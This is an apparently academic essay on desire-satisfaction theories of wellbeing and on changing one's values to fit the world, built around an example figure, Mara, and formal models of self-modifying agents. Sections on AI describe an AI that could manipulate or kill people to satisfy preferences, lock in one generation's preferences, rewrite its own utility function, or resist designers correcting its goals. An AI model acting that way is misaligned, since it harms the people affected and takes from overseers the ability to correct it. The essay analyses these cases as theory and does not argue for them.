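Zinke suggests a rule for limiting the machine: satisfy the preferences people actually have, and change them only when that is impossible. Under this rule, someone should replant the hillside if Mara wants a woodland there, but change her preference if she wants those particular trees. Zinke doubts that a preference utilitarian can justify the rule. If only the amount of satisfaction matters, existing preferences have no priority. The obvious reasons to give them priority are a person's autonomy or identity,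 not the amount of satisfaction. She fears that most other versions of the rule have the same problem.

Another way to limit the machine is to fix whose preferences count. Wei Dai's *The Preference Utilitarian's Time Inconsistency Problem* starts from a question someone asked on a utilitarian forum in 2007: wouldn't it be much easier to change people's preferences than to change the universe? A superintelligent AI told to make people's preferences match the universe might persuade everyone to be content, or kill them all and create people who were easier to satisfy.

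Wei Dai considers having the AI count only the people who exist when it makes a decision. The AI's goal would then keep changing as people are born and die, so it could better achieve its present goal by rewriting itself to always count the people alive on the day of the rewrite. The preferences of whoever happened to be alive that day would shape the whole future. A utilitarian has no more reason to favour that date than to favour the preferences people already have.

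### Three recipes for wanting what there is

There are at least three ways an agent could come to want the world as it is, and they lead it to act quite differently afterward.

Zinke's machine produces *fitted values*, a separate want for each thing that is now the case, and these need refitting when the facts change. Suppose the machine makes Mara want an open hillside, and birches then start to seed themselves there. Ten years later, her new value will be unsatisfied unless she has kept pulling up the seedlings or the machine adjusts her again. Fitted values therefore give a person plenty to do, but most of it is keeping things as they are. Only wants about the past, such as the day the last dinosaur died, or about a particular date can stay satisfied whatever happens later.

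The second recipe is *blanket approval*, a single desire that whatever happens should happen. It never needs adjusting because it is satisfied whatever happens. The machine in Forrester (2024), *The Desire Machine*, has much the same effect. It makes people desire everything that actually happens and then sends them back into the real world. Forrester thinks they would lose all motivation and slide into "a pitiable lethargy".

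It seems right that Mara would lose motivation. If she will approve of whatever she does, her approval gives her no reason to plant trees rather than leave the hillside alone. But she wouldn't necessarily become lethargic, because staying in bed is no more attractive to her than getting up. She might carry on as before out of habit.

It is also doubtful that blanket approval is a desire at all. Skow's *Preferentism and the Paradox of Desire* (2009) describes an account on which a desire sorts possible worlds into desired and undesired ones, and disposes a person to bring about a desired one. Blanket approval counts every possible world as desired, so it doesn't sort them.

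The third recipe is *indifference*, in which the agent ranks no outcome above any other. An indifferent agent has no more reason than an approving one to choose one action over another, which raises the question of whether the two differ.

### Utility 1 everywhere

Decision theorists describe an agent's preferences with a utility function, which gives each outcome a number. The agent prefers the option with the higher expected number. Giving every outcome a utility of 1 therefore describes the same agent as giving every outcome 0, because either way the agent has no preference between options. This is true even though one might use the first to describe a perfectly satisfied agent and the second to describe an agent that cares about nothing.

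This is because the zero and the unit of a utility scale are arbitrary, as they are for temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit. If three outcomes have utilities of 0, 6 and 10, the agent prefers the middle outcome for certain, with a utility of 6, to an even chance of the other two, with an expected utility of 5. Doubling the three utilities and adding 3 gives 3, 15 and 23. The certain outcome now has a utility of 15 and the gamble an expected utility of 13, so the agent makes the same choice. In general, if *u* describes an agent's preferences, so does *a* × *u* + *b* for any positive *a* and any *b*. Subtracting 1 therefore turns "1 everywhere" into "0 everywhere" without changing any preference.

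The formula for the chess-playing utility agent gives the same result. If *u*(*s*), the utility of a state, is always 1, every action is worth 1, because the probabilities add up to 1, and if it is always 0, every action is worth 0. Either way, the agent has no reason to win the game rather than knock over the board. Setting all its utilities to the maximum to make it perfectly satisfied would only remove its preferences.

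The strengths of Mara's desires have an arbitrary unit but, unlike utilities, a zero that isn't arbitrary, since a strength of 0 means that she doesn't have the desire. Her scores therefore contain information that a utility function leaves out. This may be one reason to base a theory of wellbeing on desires rather than preferences. Another, which Barrett gives, is that theorists who think wellbeing depends on a person's own attitudes need desires to compare one person's wellbeing with another's.

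Whether an indifferent agent has satisfied values or none depends on what a desire is. Two people might accept any outcome as readily as any other, though one finds everything equally delightful and the other finds everything equally dull. The same utility function describes both. If a desire is a disposition to bring something about, neither has any desires. If it consists in pleasure when something seems to be the case, the delighted person has a great many, and all of them may be satisfied. Heathwood's test of genuine attraction also seems to imply that she has desires. But she wouldn't mind losing any of the things that delight her, and people usually mind losing what they want.

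The bored person is easier to classify because she has no desires. On the simple desire theory, her score is therefore 0, which is neither good nor bad. Forrester thinks that someone with no desires would be better off gaining some, and that is hard to deny. But on the simple theory, this can be true only if some of the new desires would be satisfied.

### Mara's scores

The table shows how Mara does after the felling, judged by whatever values she holds at the end. In the last two rows, her wants have changed. The net score is the strength of her satisfied desires minus the strength of her frustrated ones, as in the version of desire theory that Skow discusses.

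| What happens to Mara | Wants she then has | Satisfied | Net score | Feels at peace? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Woodland 6, brother 3, peace 1 | 3 of 10 | −4 | No |
| She takes the drug | Woodland 6, brother 3, peace 1 | 4 of 10 | −2 | Yes |
| She deletes her unsatisfied wants | Brother 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 | Not necessarily |
| She also comes to want open ground | Open ground 6, brother 3 | 9 of 9 | 9 | Not necessarily |

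Judging her by her original values would give a different result for the last two rows. Even by her final values, the result depends on the measure. Both changes of value leave all her wants satisfied, so wanting the open ground adds nothing if the measure is the *proportion* of desire satisfied. She could even stop caring about her brother, keep only a satisfied wish for salted peanuts, and still score 100 per cent. If the measure is the *total*, 9 is better than 3, and the machine should keep adding wants about fish and dinosaurs.

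Van der Deijl and Brouwer argue that no version of the desire theory deals plausibly with people who gain or lose desires. Barrett defends the total view against them. The peanuts example is a good reason to prefer totals to proportions, but the fish example makes the total view look odd as well.

A desire theorist can exclude the fish case by adding the awareness requirement from *Concurrent Awareness Desire Satisfactionism*, because nobody knows whether the number of fish in the Amazon is even. Mara would keep her 9, since she can see the hillside and knows that her brother is well. Heathwood's requirement is harder to meet. If the machine merely disposed her to keep the ground clear, and nothing about open ground appealed to her, her new want would not count and she would be back to 3 of 3.

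Mara could score 9 of 9 without any pleasant feeling. She wants the hillside to be open, and it is, but she may still be gloomy for an unrelated reason, such as bad sleep. However, people who are gloomy usually want to stop being gloomy. To keep Mara's score perfect, the machine would have to delete that wish every time it came back.

Forrester assumes that people who leave the desire machine enjoy themselves, because they approve of everything they experience. Hedonism and the desire theory would then both imply that people should enter, but the two theories usually conflict over Nozick's experience machine. If Mara's new values bring her no pleasure, though, she has no hedonistic reason to adopt them.

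Wireheading and value-adjustment can therefore each succeed completely where the other fails. A stronger drug could keep Mara in bliss for the rest of her life while her score stayed at 4 of 10, whereas with new values she could have everything she wanted and never have another pleasant day. The methods also leave her with different reasons for acting. If someone gave her oak saplings, she would still have a reason to plant them after wireheading, though she might be too contented to bother, but after adjusting her values she would have a reason to keep them off the hill.

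Forrester thinks the desire machine is arguably worse than the experience machine. Someone in the experience machine is pitiable because of her circumstances, since everything meaningful in her life rests on a false belief, while someone who has used the desire machine is pitiable because of the person she has become. This judgment seems fair for people who approve of everything, including every injustice, but harsh for Mara, who has only come to like a hillside.

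### Cases in between

Some interventions would change both feelings and values. Suppose an electrode fills Mara with bliss and also erases her want for the woodland. She still wants peace and her brother's recovery, and she scores 4 of 4. The bliss is wireheading, though it also satisfies her want for peace. Erasing her want for the woodland is value-adjustment, because it removes a want worth 6 points that would otherwise be frustrated.

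In practice it might be hard to tell whether the electrode had removed the want or only outweighed it. A commenter on Wei Dai's essay recalls a friend who, while addicted to heroin, realised that he was failing out of school and slowly dying, but none of it mattered to him as long as there was heroin. He may have stopped caring about his life, or he may still have cared about it, but much less than about the next dose.

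One test would be to offer Mara, while the current is on, a button that brings the woodland back and leaves her bliss unchanged. If she presses it, she still wants the woodland. If she can't see why anyone would press it, she has probably stopped wanting the woodland, at least for now.

The same button would help classify a drug that makes Mara indifferent. If the drug removed all her wants without giving her any pleasure, it would be value-adjustment by deletion alone, not wireheading, and her score would be 0 of 0. But the drug might only sap her drive, as a shortage of dopamine can, so that she still values the same things but is too listless to pursue them. She would then press the button if someone put it under her finger, and her score would still be 3 of 10.

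A person who comes to value only pleasure needs both methods. Suppose the machine replaces all Mara's wants with a single want for pleasure, of strength 10. While she is miserable, she scores 0 of 10. Once she takes a strong enough drug, she is in bliss and scores 10 of 10. If she had taken the same drug with her original values, she could have felt the same but scored 4 of 10.

The desire theory implies that this version of Mara has done very well. Bramble (2016) gives a reason to doubt this in *Experience Machine*. He argues that we tend to feel that the rare people who would happily plug into Nozick's machine are making a mistake, and not just about what they want. We don't conclude that plugging in would be best for them. If so, the experience machine is a problem for desire theories as well as for hedonism, as *The Experience Machine Objection to Desire Satisfactionism* (2017) also argues.

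A desire theorist might reply that we feel this way because we care about reality ourselves and can't quite imagine not caring. Bramble says he shares the feeling even though he very much doubts that he wants contact with reality for its own sake. That is some evidence against the reply, though it relies on one philosopher's introspection.

### Desires that get in the way

Some desires would cause trouble even for a perfect machine. Zinke mentions a preference that this very preference not be interfered with. The machine can't change it without violating it, and her advice to start at the top of the hierarchy doesn't help, because a preference about itself has no place there. She answers that satisfying all the person's other preferences could outweigh this one violation, which is true if total satisfaction is what counts.

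A desire that this very desire not be satisfied is worse, because it is satisfied if and only if it isn't. Skow suggests that nobody can have such a desire, since possible worlds can't be consistently sorted into those that would satisfy it and those that would not. A person might say she had it, and even believe it, but she would be wrong.

It is harder to deny that people can want to be badly off. Skow describes a self-loathing man in a bar who wants his life to go badly for its own sake, not as a punishment. Fred Feldman noticed that the desire theory has trouble with this wish. In Skow's example, the man's other desires, for things like cold beer and warm weather, give him a net score of −6, and his wish to be badly off has a strength of 10.

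- If the wish is satisfied, his score is 10 − 6 = 4. He is well off, so the wish is not satisfied.
- If the wish is frustrated, his score is −10 − 6 = −16. He is badly off, so the wish is satisfied.

Skow's solution is to let desires be satisfied to a degree, from −1 for complete frustration to 1 for complete satisfaction. Someone who wants to run a marathon in three hours and takes three hours and one minute has surely got part of what he wanted. Let *W* be the self-loathing man's wellbeing, and suppose that it can range from −*M* to *M*. In the simplest version, his wish is satisfied to degree −*W*/*M*, so that it is completely satisfied when he is as badly off as possible. Then

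*W* = −6 + 10 × (−*W*/*M*), which gives *W* = −6*M*/(*M* + 10).

If *M* is 20, for example, *W* is −4. The wish is satisfied to degree 0.2 and adds 2 to the −6 from his other desires. He is badly off, but slightly less so than he would be without the wish.

A consistent answer exists as long as the degree of satisfaction varies smoothly with wellbeing, even if it doesn't follow the simple formula. But Skow has to deny that anyone can have a wish to be badly off that is completely satisfied just below zero and not satisfied at all from zero upwards. He doubts that anyone could tell by introspection that they had such a wish, which seems right.

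Even with degrees, the adjustment machine can't satisfy everything the man wants. If it satisfied all his other desires, he would be well off, which would frustrate his wish to be badly off, so the machine would have to delete that wish.

The machine also changes some of the facts that Mara's values are meant to match. Mara currently has no preference about the fish in the Amazon, so the machine should make her want to have no preference about them. But the number of fish is either even or odd, so the machine should also make her want whichever is the case, and this frustrates the first want. The machine could avoid the conflict by ignoring facts about Mara's own preferences, but then it would no longer make her want everything that is the case.

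## Whether the old values or the new ones judge the change

Mara scores 9 of 9 for coming to want open ground only if we judge her by the values she ends up with. We get a different score if we use her original values, and the difference matters most before the felling, while she can still act.

Suppose the timber company has just announced its plans. If Mara campaigns, she has an even chance of saving the woodland. She can instead adjust her values today, so that she has a desire of strength 6 for open ground and no longer wants to feel at peace. She then won't campaign, and the company will certainly fell the trees. Her brother recovers either way, and campaigning brings her no peace.

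By her original values, campaigning scores ½ × 6 + 3 = 6 out of 10, and adjusting scores only the 3 points for her brother. By her new values, adjusting scores 9 out of 9, and campaigning scores 6 because it leaves only an even chance of open ground.

| | By her original values | By the new values | By whichever values she ends up with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign | 6 of 10 | 6 of 9 | 6 of 10 |
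| Adjust at once | 3 of 10 | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 |

(Subtracting her frustrated desires, as the net score does, would lower some of these numbers but wouldn't change which option comes out ahead.)

If Mara can wait, a better plan is to campaign first and adjust her values only if she loses. By her original values this is worth 6, the same as campaigning alone, and she ends up with 9 points whether she wins or loses. Once the trees are permanently gone, adjusting is no worse by her original values than not adjusting, unless she also wanted to keep caring about the woodland. The standards conflict much more if she has to choose between acting on a value and changing it, so we will assume that she can adjust only today.

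### Agents that can rewrite their goals

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) models this kind of choice mathematically. At each step, the agent acts in the world and chooses its utility function for the next step. Its utility function scores each step between 0 and 1. The agent cares less about later steps, so it multiplies a score *k* steps away by γᵏ, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. A score of 1 at every step is then worth 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), or 10 if γ is 0.9.

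The agent might value a plan at step *t* in three ways. Let *h*ₖ be everything that has happened up to step *k*, and *u*ₖ the agent's utility function at step *k*. Each sum below runs over all steps from *t* onwards, and the agent tries to maximize the sum's expected value.

- A hedonistic agent uses Σ γᵏ⁻ᵗ × *u*ₖ₊₁(*h*ₖ). It scores each future step by the utility function it will have by then.
- An ignorant agent uses Σ γᵏ⁻ᵗ × *u*ₜ(*h*ₖ). It scores the future by its present utility function, but predicts that it will go on acting as it now plans, whatever it does to itself.
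- A realistic agent also uses Σ γᵏ⁻ᵗ × *u*ₜ(*h*ₖ), but it correctly predicts how changing itself would change what it does.

The name "hedonistic" is slightly misleading, because the agent need not feel pleasure or anything else. It only aims for its future evaluations to be high.

The paper proves a theorem about each agent. Theorem 14 concerns the hedonistic one. Let *u*′ be the utility function that gives every possible history a score of 1, and let π′ be the plan of adopting *u*′ and keeping it. Then for any other plan π and any history *h*,

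V(π, *h*) ≤ V(π′, *h*) = 1/(1 − γ).

No plan beats setting the utility to 1, and it makes no difference what the agent does in the world while it does so.

By Theorem 15, the ignorant agent gives the same value to two plans that differ only in how it modifies itself. It therefore has no reason to avoid a disastrous modification, and may make one by accident. An ignorant Mara might adjust her values on the morning of a protest and still expect to attend that afternoon.

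Theorem 16 says that if a realistic agent starts with the best plan π₁, then every plan πₜ that it later gives itself does equally well by its original utility function:

Q₁(*h*, πₜ(*h*)) = Q₁(*h*, π₁(*h*)),

where Q₁ is the value, by *u*₁, of taking a given action after history *h*. The proof goes step by step. If the agent is choosing as well as possible by *u*₁, it won't install a plan that does worse by *u*₁, so it will also choose as well as possible at the next step, and so on. The theorem covers only situations the agent actually gets into, and it allows harmless changes, such as rewriting its code to run faster.

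In the paper's example, an agent plays chess by typing its moves and receives a reward between 0 and 1 after each. It discovers a bug that lets it type a command setting its own utility to 1 whatever happens. Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.9 and, using invented rewards, the agent earns an average of 0.5 per step if it leaves its utility function unchanged. If it changes the function, it has no reason to play well and earns an average of 0.05 per step.

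| Type of agent | Value of playing on | Value of rewriting its utility | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 5 | 10 | Rewrites |
| Ignorant | 5 | 5 | Either |
| Realistic | 5 | 0.5 | Plays on |

Rewriting is actually worth 0.5 by the original utility function in all three rows. The ignorant agent estimates its value at 5 only because it expects to keep playing well.

The hedonistic agent's choice is strange because a utility of 1 everywhere would leave it with no preferences, just as a utility of 0 everywhere would. Yet it treats the first as the best possible outcome and the second as the worst. It is pursuing a high number rather than the satisfaction of anything it wants. Mara's choice is less strange, because she would want the open ground after adjusting. But if she adjusts because she will then score 9 of 9, she is reasoning as the hedonistic agent does, by scoring each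 future with the values she would have in it.

Everitt and colleagues distinguish this kind of self-modification from wireheading, which they define as subverting the rewards or evidence that come from the environment. Their theorem about realistic agents does not rule out wireheading, because an agent that values only its reward can preserve that value and still tamper with the reward signal.

### Why agents might protect their goals

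In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that any sufficiently intelligent system will tend to preserve its goals. If an agent changes its goal, its future versions will no longer work towards the present one. That makes the present goal less likely to be achieved, so the change is a mistake when judged by that goal. If Mara stops wanting the woodland, for example, nobody will run her campaign.

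The theorems show that an agent needs more than intelligence to keep its goals. It must foresee what changing them would do, and it must judge the future by the goals it has now. A hedonistic agent would rewrite its goals at the first opportunity, however intelligent it was.

So Omohundro's argument can't show that an agent ought to judge the change by its present values, because it works only for agents that already do. Everitt and colleagues measure an agent's performance by its original utility function, so, as they admit, it is nearly tautological that realistic agents perform well. The measure makes sense for a machine if its designers gave it the utility function they wanted it to have, but Mara has no designer whose wishes could settle whether to judge the change by the old values or the new ones.

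Protecting one's goals also has drawbacks. According to Everitt and colleagues, a realistic agent would resist designers who tried to correct a badly specified goal. If its designers had built it to learn its values gradually, it would have an incentive to stop learning and keep the ones it had. A person who guarded her values this thoroughly would have to avoid any book or friend that might change them.

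### When changing a value serves it

Sometimes an agent can get what it wants only by ceasing to want it. The standard case in *Persons and the Satisfaction of Preferences* (Macintosh 1993) involves marbles. I have many, you have none, and you want as many of mine as you can get. I'm tired of guarding them, so I offer you five if you come to want exactly five. If you refuse, you get none. Five is better than none by your present desire, so Macintosh thinks you should change that desire.

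Other cases have the same structure. People may cooperate with you only if you really want to cooperate with them. An enemy may refrain from attacking only if you would really want to retaliate. In Macintosh's extreme example, Christ prevents an attack by acquiring the values of Dr Strangelove. A person could make such a change without a direct act of will, by taking a pill, undergoing hypnotherapy or keeping different company.

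These cases don't contradict Theorem 16. Everitt and colleagues assume that what happens to the agent depends on what it does in the world, not on how it has changed its own utility function. The owner of the marbles breaks this assumption because he responds to what you *want*. The more easily others can tell what an agent values, the more often the agent may benefit from changing its values.

Mara could face such an offer. Suppose the company will spare two-thirds of the woodland if she comes to want only that part, because it could then trust her not to fight for the rest. If saving two-thirds counts for 4 of her 6 points, accepting is worth 4 + 3 = 7 by her original values, compared with 6 for campaigning. She should accept even if she gives her future values no weight.

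Macintosh also considers a worse offer, in which someone gives you five marbles only if you come to *hate* marbles, and then forces them on you. You would get more of what you now want, but by then you wouldn't want it. He thinks accepting is still rational, because you have to choose by the preferences you have when choosing. The offer is the reverse of Mara's plan to adjust at once, which frustrates her current values and satisfies her later ones.

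One might object that you can't satisfy a desire by getting rid of it, because no desire is left to satisfy. Macintosh replies that people buy life insurance because they want their families to have enough money after they die, when they will no longer want anything. He accepts, though, that people benefit only from getting what they still want. If you inherit the baseball cards you longed for as a child but no longer care about, your old wish has come true, but you are no better off. It can therefore be rational to aim at something other than what will benefit you. Mara might be right to campaign even if adjusting would make her better off.

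Macintosh distinguishes three theories of rational choice, which give Mara different advice:

- Bring about what you want now, whether or not you will still want it when it happens. Mara should campaign, or accept the company's offer if it makes one.
- Get as much as possible of what you want while you want it, counting future wants equally with present ones. Mara should adjust. Macintosh calls this theory Stoic, because it tells people to want only what they can get.
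- Get as much as possible of what you want now, but count it only if you still want it when you get it. Mara should campaign, and nobody should ever give up a want in order to satisfy it.

He defends the first. He argues that preferring one thing to another means being disposed to choose it, so a theory that tells people to act against their present preferences can't be a theory of how to pursue their ends. Someone may take her future satisfaction into account, but only because she cares about it now. This is a strong argument about choosing means to ends, but it doesn't show whose ends should count when an agent is deciding which ends to have.

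### Whether present values have special authority

The philosopher Yoaav Isaacs holds a similar view. Strohmaier and Messerli report in *Preference Change* that he thinks an agent should maximise expected utility by its current beliefs and current utilities, even if that means stopping its future self from getting what it wants. An agent's present preferences may take its future ones into account, whether to help satisfy them or to thwart them. A man called Luke who realises that he will want to retire and go fishing may start saving for it. But Strohmaier and Messerli point out that he might instead despise his future self's laziness and save less, so that he can't afford to retire.

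Macintosh argues that nobody could give future preferences the same standing as present ones. Suppose you now prefer spending your money on films to buying a house, but at fifty you will prefer the house. To follow both preferences, you would have to prefer films to a house and also a house to films. The example shows only that you can't follow both completely. You could still give each some weight and form a single, consistent ranking.

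Edna Ullmann-Margalit suggested using the agent's higher-order preferences instead. On her view, Mara should ask which values she would prefer to have, and if she wants to go on caring about the woodland, she should not adjust. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, objects that higher-order preferences often change along with the others. After adjusting, Mara might be glad to be someone who loves open hillsides, and she would then have to choose between her old higher-order preferences and her new ones. Pettigrew also sees no reason why higher-order preferences should take priority when they conflict with lower-order ones. Someone who enjoys spy novels but wishes she preferred Virginia Woolf could resolve the conflict by dropping the wish.

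Judging each moment by the values the person holds at that moment also fails. Pettigrew imagines Chinara, who badly wants to have written a novel. She will want this throughout the years of writing, but writers have told her that the desire will probably vanish once she finishes. If it does, she will never have a finished novel while still wanting one, so by this standard her work gains her nothing. Yet writing the novel is surely not irrational.

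This standard does work well for mere tastes. Pettigrew's brother hated broccoli and refused to learn to like it because he would then end up eating it. His argument is a joke because he cares about broccoli only for the pleasure of eating it, which he would get if his taste changed. The same goes for changing Ann's preference from apples to bananas. Mara's value is different because she wants the woodland for its own sake, so liking open ground would not give her more of something she wanted all along.

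Voorhoeve argues in *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare* that when such values change, neither the present standard nor the future one is acceptable. His example is Paul, a struggling artist who could become a successful banker and acquire a banker's values. By his artist's values, the best possible life is being a successful artist, which scores 1, and the worst is being a struggling artist who has a banker's values, which scores 0. Paul would be indifferent between his present life and a gamble with an 80 per cent chance of the best life and a 20 per cent chance of the worst, so his present life scores 0.8. Being a banker with a banker's values scores only 0.3 by his artist's values, but if he became that banker, he would score his life at 1.

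If we judge each life by the values Paul would have in it, banking scores higher, 1 to 0.8, so turning him into a banker would do more for him than helping him keep his love of art. Voorhoeve thinks this neglects how deeply people care about having the values they want to have. A good friend, for example, takes steps to go on caring about her friend. Someone who ranked possible values only by how easily she could satisfy them couldn't be committed to any person or cause.

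If we judge by Paul's present values instead, art scores higher, at 0.8 to 0.3. But suppose he becomes a banker anyway, through the influence of the people around him and without coercion, and is delighted with his life. Turning him back into a struggling artist would then count as an improvement for him, because we would still be judging by values he had given up.

A compromise between the old and new values can have both faults. Voorhoeve considers averaging a person's preferences, weighted by how long he holds them. If Paul has an artist's values for thirty years and then a banker's for ten, evening classes in art appreciation might count as good for the banker even though he sees no point in them. Voorhoeve concludes that public policy should measure welfare by a list of goods that people with different values can all recognise, such as health, leisure, friendship and the means to keep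 or develop the values one wants. Such a list may be fairer to Paul the artist and Paul the banker than either set of his values. But it gives Mara little guidance, because most lists would leave out what her problem is about.

In the example, the best life by Paul's values as an artist and the best life by his values as a banker both score 1. Comparing 0.8 with 1 therefore assumes that these two lives count equally. The second half of the dilemma doesn't need this assumption, because on any scale he would accept, Paul the banker prefers to stay as he is.

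If only present values count, it also matters which moment counts as the present. Wei Dai's AI that counts only the people alive when it decides would permanently lock in their preferences as its goal, and Mara at thirty would have a similar reason to lock in hers. But she had the same reason at twenty and will have it again at forty. A commenter on *The Preference Utilitarian’s Time Inconsistency Problem* replies that an AI would do this only if someone had programmed it badly, because "current utility function" is ambiguous when the function changes over time. The AI could aim to satisfy today's people at all times, or it could aim, at each time, to satisfy the people alive then. With the second aim, it would gain nothing by locking in today's preferences. The second aim avoids privileging an arbitrary date, but for a single person it means judging each moment by the values held at that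 moment, which brings back the case for adjusting one's values.

Wei Dai also mentions Robin Hanson's proposal to count everybody's preferences, including those of people who could exist but never will. If this meant giving equal weight to every logically possible utility function, the total would be zero, because each function has an exact opposite. A possible Mara who wants trees, for example, would be cancelled out by another who wants them felled. Any sensible compromise must therefore restrict whose values count or give some more weight than others.

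### Weighing past, present and future values

Pettigrew proposes to treat a person's past, present and future selves as a group that has to make a decision together. The utility of an outcome is the weighted average of the utilities that the different selves give it:

*U* = α₁*U*₁ + α₂*U*₂ + … + αₙ*U*ₙ,

where the weights α add up to 1. The person then chooses the option with the highest expected utility. She uses only her present beliefs to work out the probabilities, because those beliefs should already reflect her evidence. Her present values, by contrast, don't already include her future ones.

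We can divide Mara's life into past, present and future selves. If she campaigns, all three have her original values and give campaigning a value of 6. If she adjusts, her past and present selves give the result 3 and her future self gives it 9. With a weight of *w* on the future self, adjusting is worth 3 × (1 − *w*) + 9*w* = 3 + 6*w*, which is more than 6 only if *w* is more than ½. If the campaign's probability of success is *p* instead of ½, campaigning is worth 3 + 6*p*, so Mara should adjust if *w* is greater than *p* and campaign if it is smaller. If the three selves have equal weight, *w* is ⅓, so she should campaign if she has better than a one-in-three chance of saving the woodland.

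Equal weights are hard to accept, however, because they often imply that people should change their values to suit the world even when they could change the world instead. Pettigrew calls this the Stoic objection. Suppose, for example, that Aneri is choosing between becoming a police officer and becoming a conservation officer. Her past and present selves rate life in the police at 2 and conservation work at 6. But if she joined the police, she would come to value conformity and rate her life at 18. If she chose conservation, her values would stay the same. With equal weights, the police job is worth (2 + 2 + 18)/3, or about 7.3, which beats the 6 for conservation. She should join if her future self gets a weight above (6 − 2)/(18 − 2) = ¼. Pettigrew says that people who change their values this readily look as if they have sold out.

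His remedy is to give more weight to selves whose values are closer to the present self's, counting only the values that bear on the decision. A future Mara who had changed her taste in music but still loved the woodland would count almost fully, while one who wanted the hillside bare would count for much less.

This also stops a future self from getting its way just by wanting something strongly. Fernando can sign a binding agreement to give a tenth of his pension to charity, but he knows that when he retires he will want to keep the money for his children. The more intensely his later self would want to keep it, the further that self's values are from his present ones, and the less they count.

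The remedy gives present values much of the authority they were supposed to share. The more a change would alter someone, the less the altered self's judgement counts in deciding whether it was an improvement. A man who despises his neighbours could discount the values of the kinder man he might become. But Pettigrew wants people to be able to escape narrow values, so he leaves them considerable freedom in setting the weights.

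This freedom worries Strohmaier and Messerli, who show how much can depend on the details. Anne is deciding whether to settle down with a child or go on travelling. She gives her past self a weight of 0.1, her present self 0.6 and her future self 0.3. Her past and future selves rate settling at 2 and travelling at 1, while her present self rates them the other way round. Travelling scores 1.6 and settling 1.4. But if she splits the future weight equally between that future self and another possible one that would rate settling at 5, settling rises to 1.85 and comes out ahead. Strohmaier and Messerli doubt that decision theory alone can tell people which weights are reasonable, and they object to using moral ideas such as selling out to decide. They add that people may not know their past values either, since they often misremember how good or bad an experience was.

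Still, the rule explains why adjusting seems so much worse before the felling than after it. While Mara has a good chance of saving the woodland, she can justify giving up only by putting a lot of weight on her future self. Once she has no chance, *p* is 0, and any weight on her future self favours adjusting. But this follows only if the 6 points for open ground are a real gain to her, and some desire theorists deny that creating a desire and satisfying it does anyone any good.

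## Whether a newly created satisfied desire benefits anyone

Mara's 6 points for open ground come from a desire she acquires only after the felling has satisfied it. Desire theorists disagree about whether satisfying such a desire benefits anyone. The political theorist Brian Barry raised the issue in 1989, in answer to Rawls's charge that people who cared only about satisfaction would have to be ready to give up any loyalty. Barry thought this follows only if the aim is for people to have as many satisfied desires as possible. He found it more plausible that the good consists in people getting what they actually want.

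Barry adapted a slogan about population, that we should make people happy but needn't make happy people. In Barry's version, a desire theorist can be "in favor of making desires satisfied, but neutral about making satisfied desires". Dietz (2023), in *Making desires satisfied, making satisfied desires*, calls the view that a person benefits from gaining a new satisfied desire *proactive*, and the view that she benefits only from the satisfaction of desires she already has *reactive*. The simple desire theory is proactive, because on that theory a life is better the more its satisfied desires outweigh its frustrated ones, wherever those desires came from.

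Dietz thinks this disagreement is substantive. On the proactive view, a satisfied desire is good to have whether or not the person wants more of them, much as pleasure is for a hedonist. On the reactive view, there is nothing that everyone needs to accumulate, and a person should just try to get whatever she wants. Many people like the desire theory because they don't want philosophers telling them what is good for them, and to them the reactive view will look like the purer version of the theory.

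### Kate's tree and Parfit's drug

The philosopher Christoph Fehige imagines painting the tree nearest to the Sydney Opera House red and giving a woman called Kate a pill that makes her wish the tree were red. Her new wish is satisfied, but we don't seem to have done her a favour. Fehige concludes that having a satisfied preference is no better than not having the preference.

It is hard to care about the tree, though. Even if Kate had wanted a red tree there since childhood, we might doubt that painting it did much for her. So our doubt may come from the silliness of the wish rather than its newness.

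Parfit imagines injecting you with a harmless but addictive drug. Every morning for the rest of your life, you wake with an extremely strong desire for another dose, and he makes sure you always have one available. Neither the desire nor the dose is pleasant or unpleasant, as long as you don't have to wait. If each morning's desire has a strength of 9, forty years of this come to 14,600 satisfied desires and more than 130,000 points, compared with 6 for Mara's woodland.

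Parfit thought it implausible that the drug would benefit you, and he blamed this conclusion on adding up single desires. He preferred to ask which of two whole lives, or large parts of lives, a person would rather have. Most people would rather not be addicted, even if their lives contained far fewer satisfied desires. On this *global* version of the theory, the life without the drug is therefore better for them.

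We could ask Mara whether she prefers a life in which she comes to love the hillside or one in which she keeps missing the trees. But she may answer differently before and after the change, so we would still have to decide whether to judge it by her old values or her new ones. Global theorists also need a rule for counting desires because, as Hemmerich (2023) points out in *Trivially Satisfied Desires*, people can acquire new desires about their lives as a whole, such as a desire to live past the age of five.

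Theorists who want to keep adding up individual desires can reply that nothing about the dose appeals to you. Your craving then fails Heathwood's test of genuine attraction, so satisfying it doesn't benefit you, just as turning on radios didn't benefit Quinn's man. Mariqueo-Russell (2023), in *Well-being and the Problem of Unstable Desires*, replies instead that most people who got nothing out of a craving would want to be rid of it, so the addiction would frustrate a higher-order desire. The first reply seems stronger, because a different drug could also remove the wish to be rid of the craving. But the first reply doesn't work against a pill that makes Kate truly delighted by red trees.

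### Three ways of counting

Suppose that each desire has a strength *D* and is satisfied to a degree *S*, from 0 for not at all to 1 for completely. Hemmerich gives formulas for a person's wellbeing *W* under several rules, including these two:

- satisfaction minus frustration: *W* = Σ *D* × *S* − Σ *D* × (1 − *S*)
- frustration only: *W* = −Σ *D* × (1 − *S*)

Mara's net score is satisfaction minus frustration. Fehige counts only frustration, a view he calls antifrustrationism. Peter Singer compared it to a ledger in which acquiring a desire enters a debit and satisfying the desire only cancels it. This explains how painting the tree could be a favour to Kate once she wants it painted, even though creating that desire and then satisfying it is not.

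The reactive view has no formula yet because its defenders must first say which desires count as existing. The table shows what a person gains from two changes under each rule.

| Rule | Deleting a frustrated desire of strength 6 | Adding a satisfied desire of strength 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction minus frustration | 6 | 4 |
| Frustration only | 6 | 0 |
| Reactive view | 0 if the deleted desire still counts, 6 if it doesn't | 0 |

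Antifrustrationists would see no benefit in using Zinke's preference adjustment machine to create satisfied preferences, only in using it to delete frustrated ones. Under their rule, Mara scores −7 after the felling, losing 6 points for the woodland and 1 for her lack of peace. Deleting both desires would raise her score to 0, the highest possible. If she also came to love the hillside, her score would still be 0.

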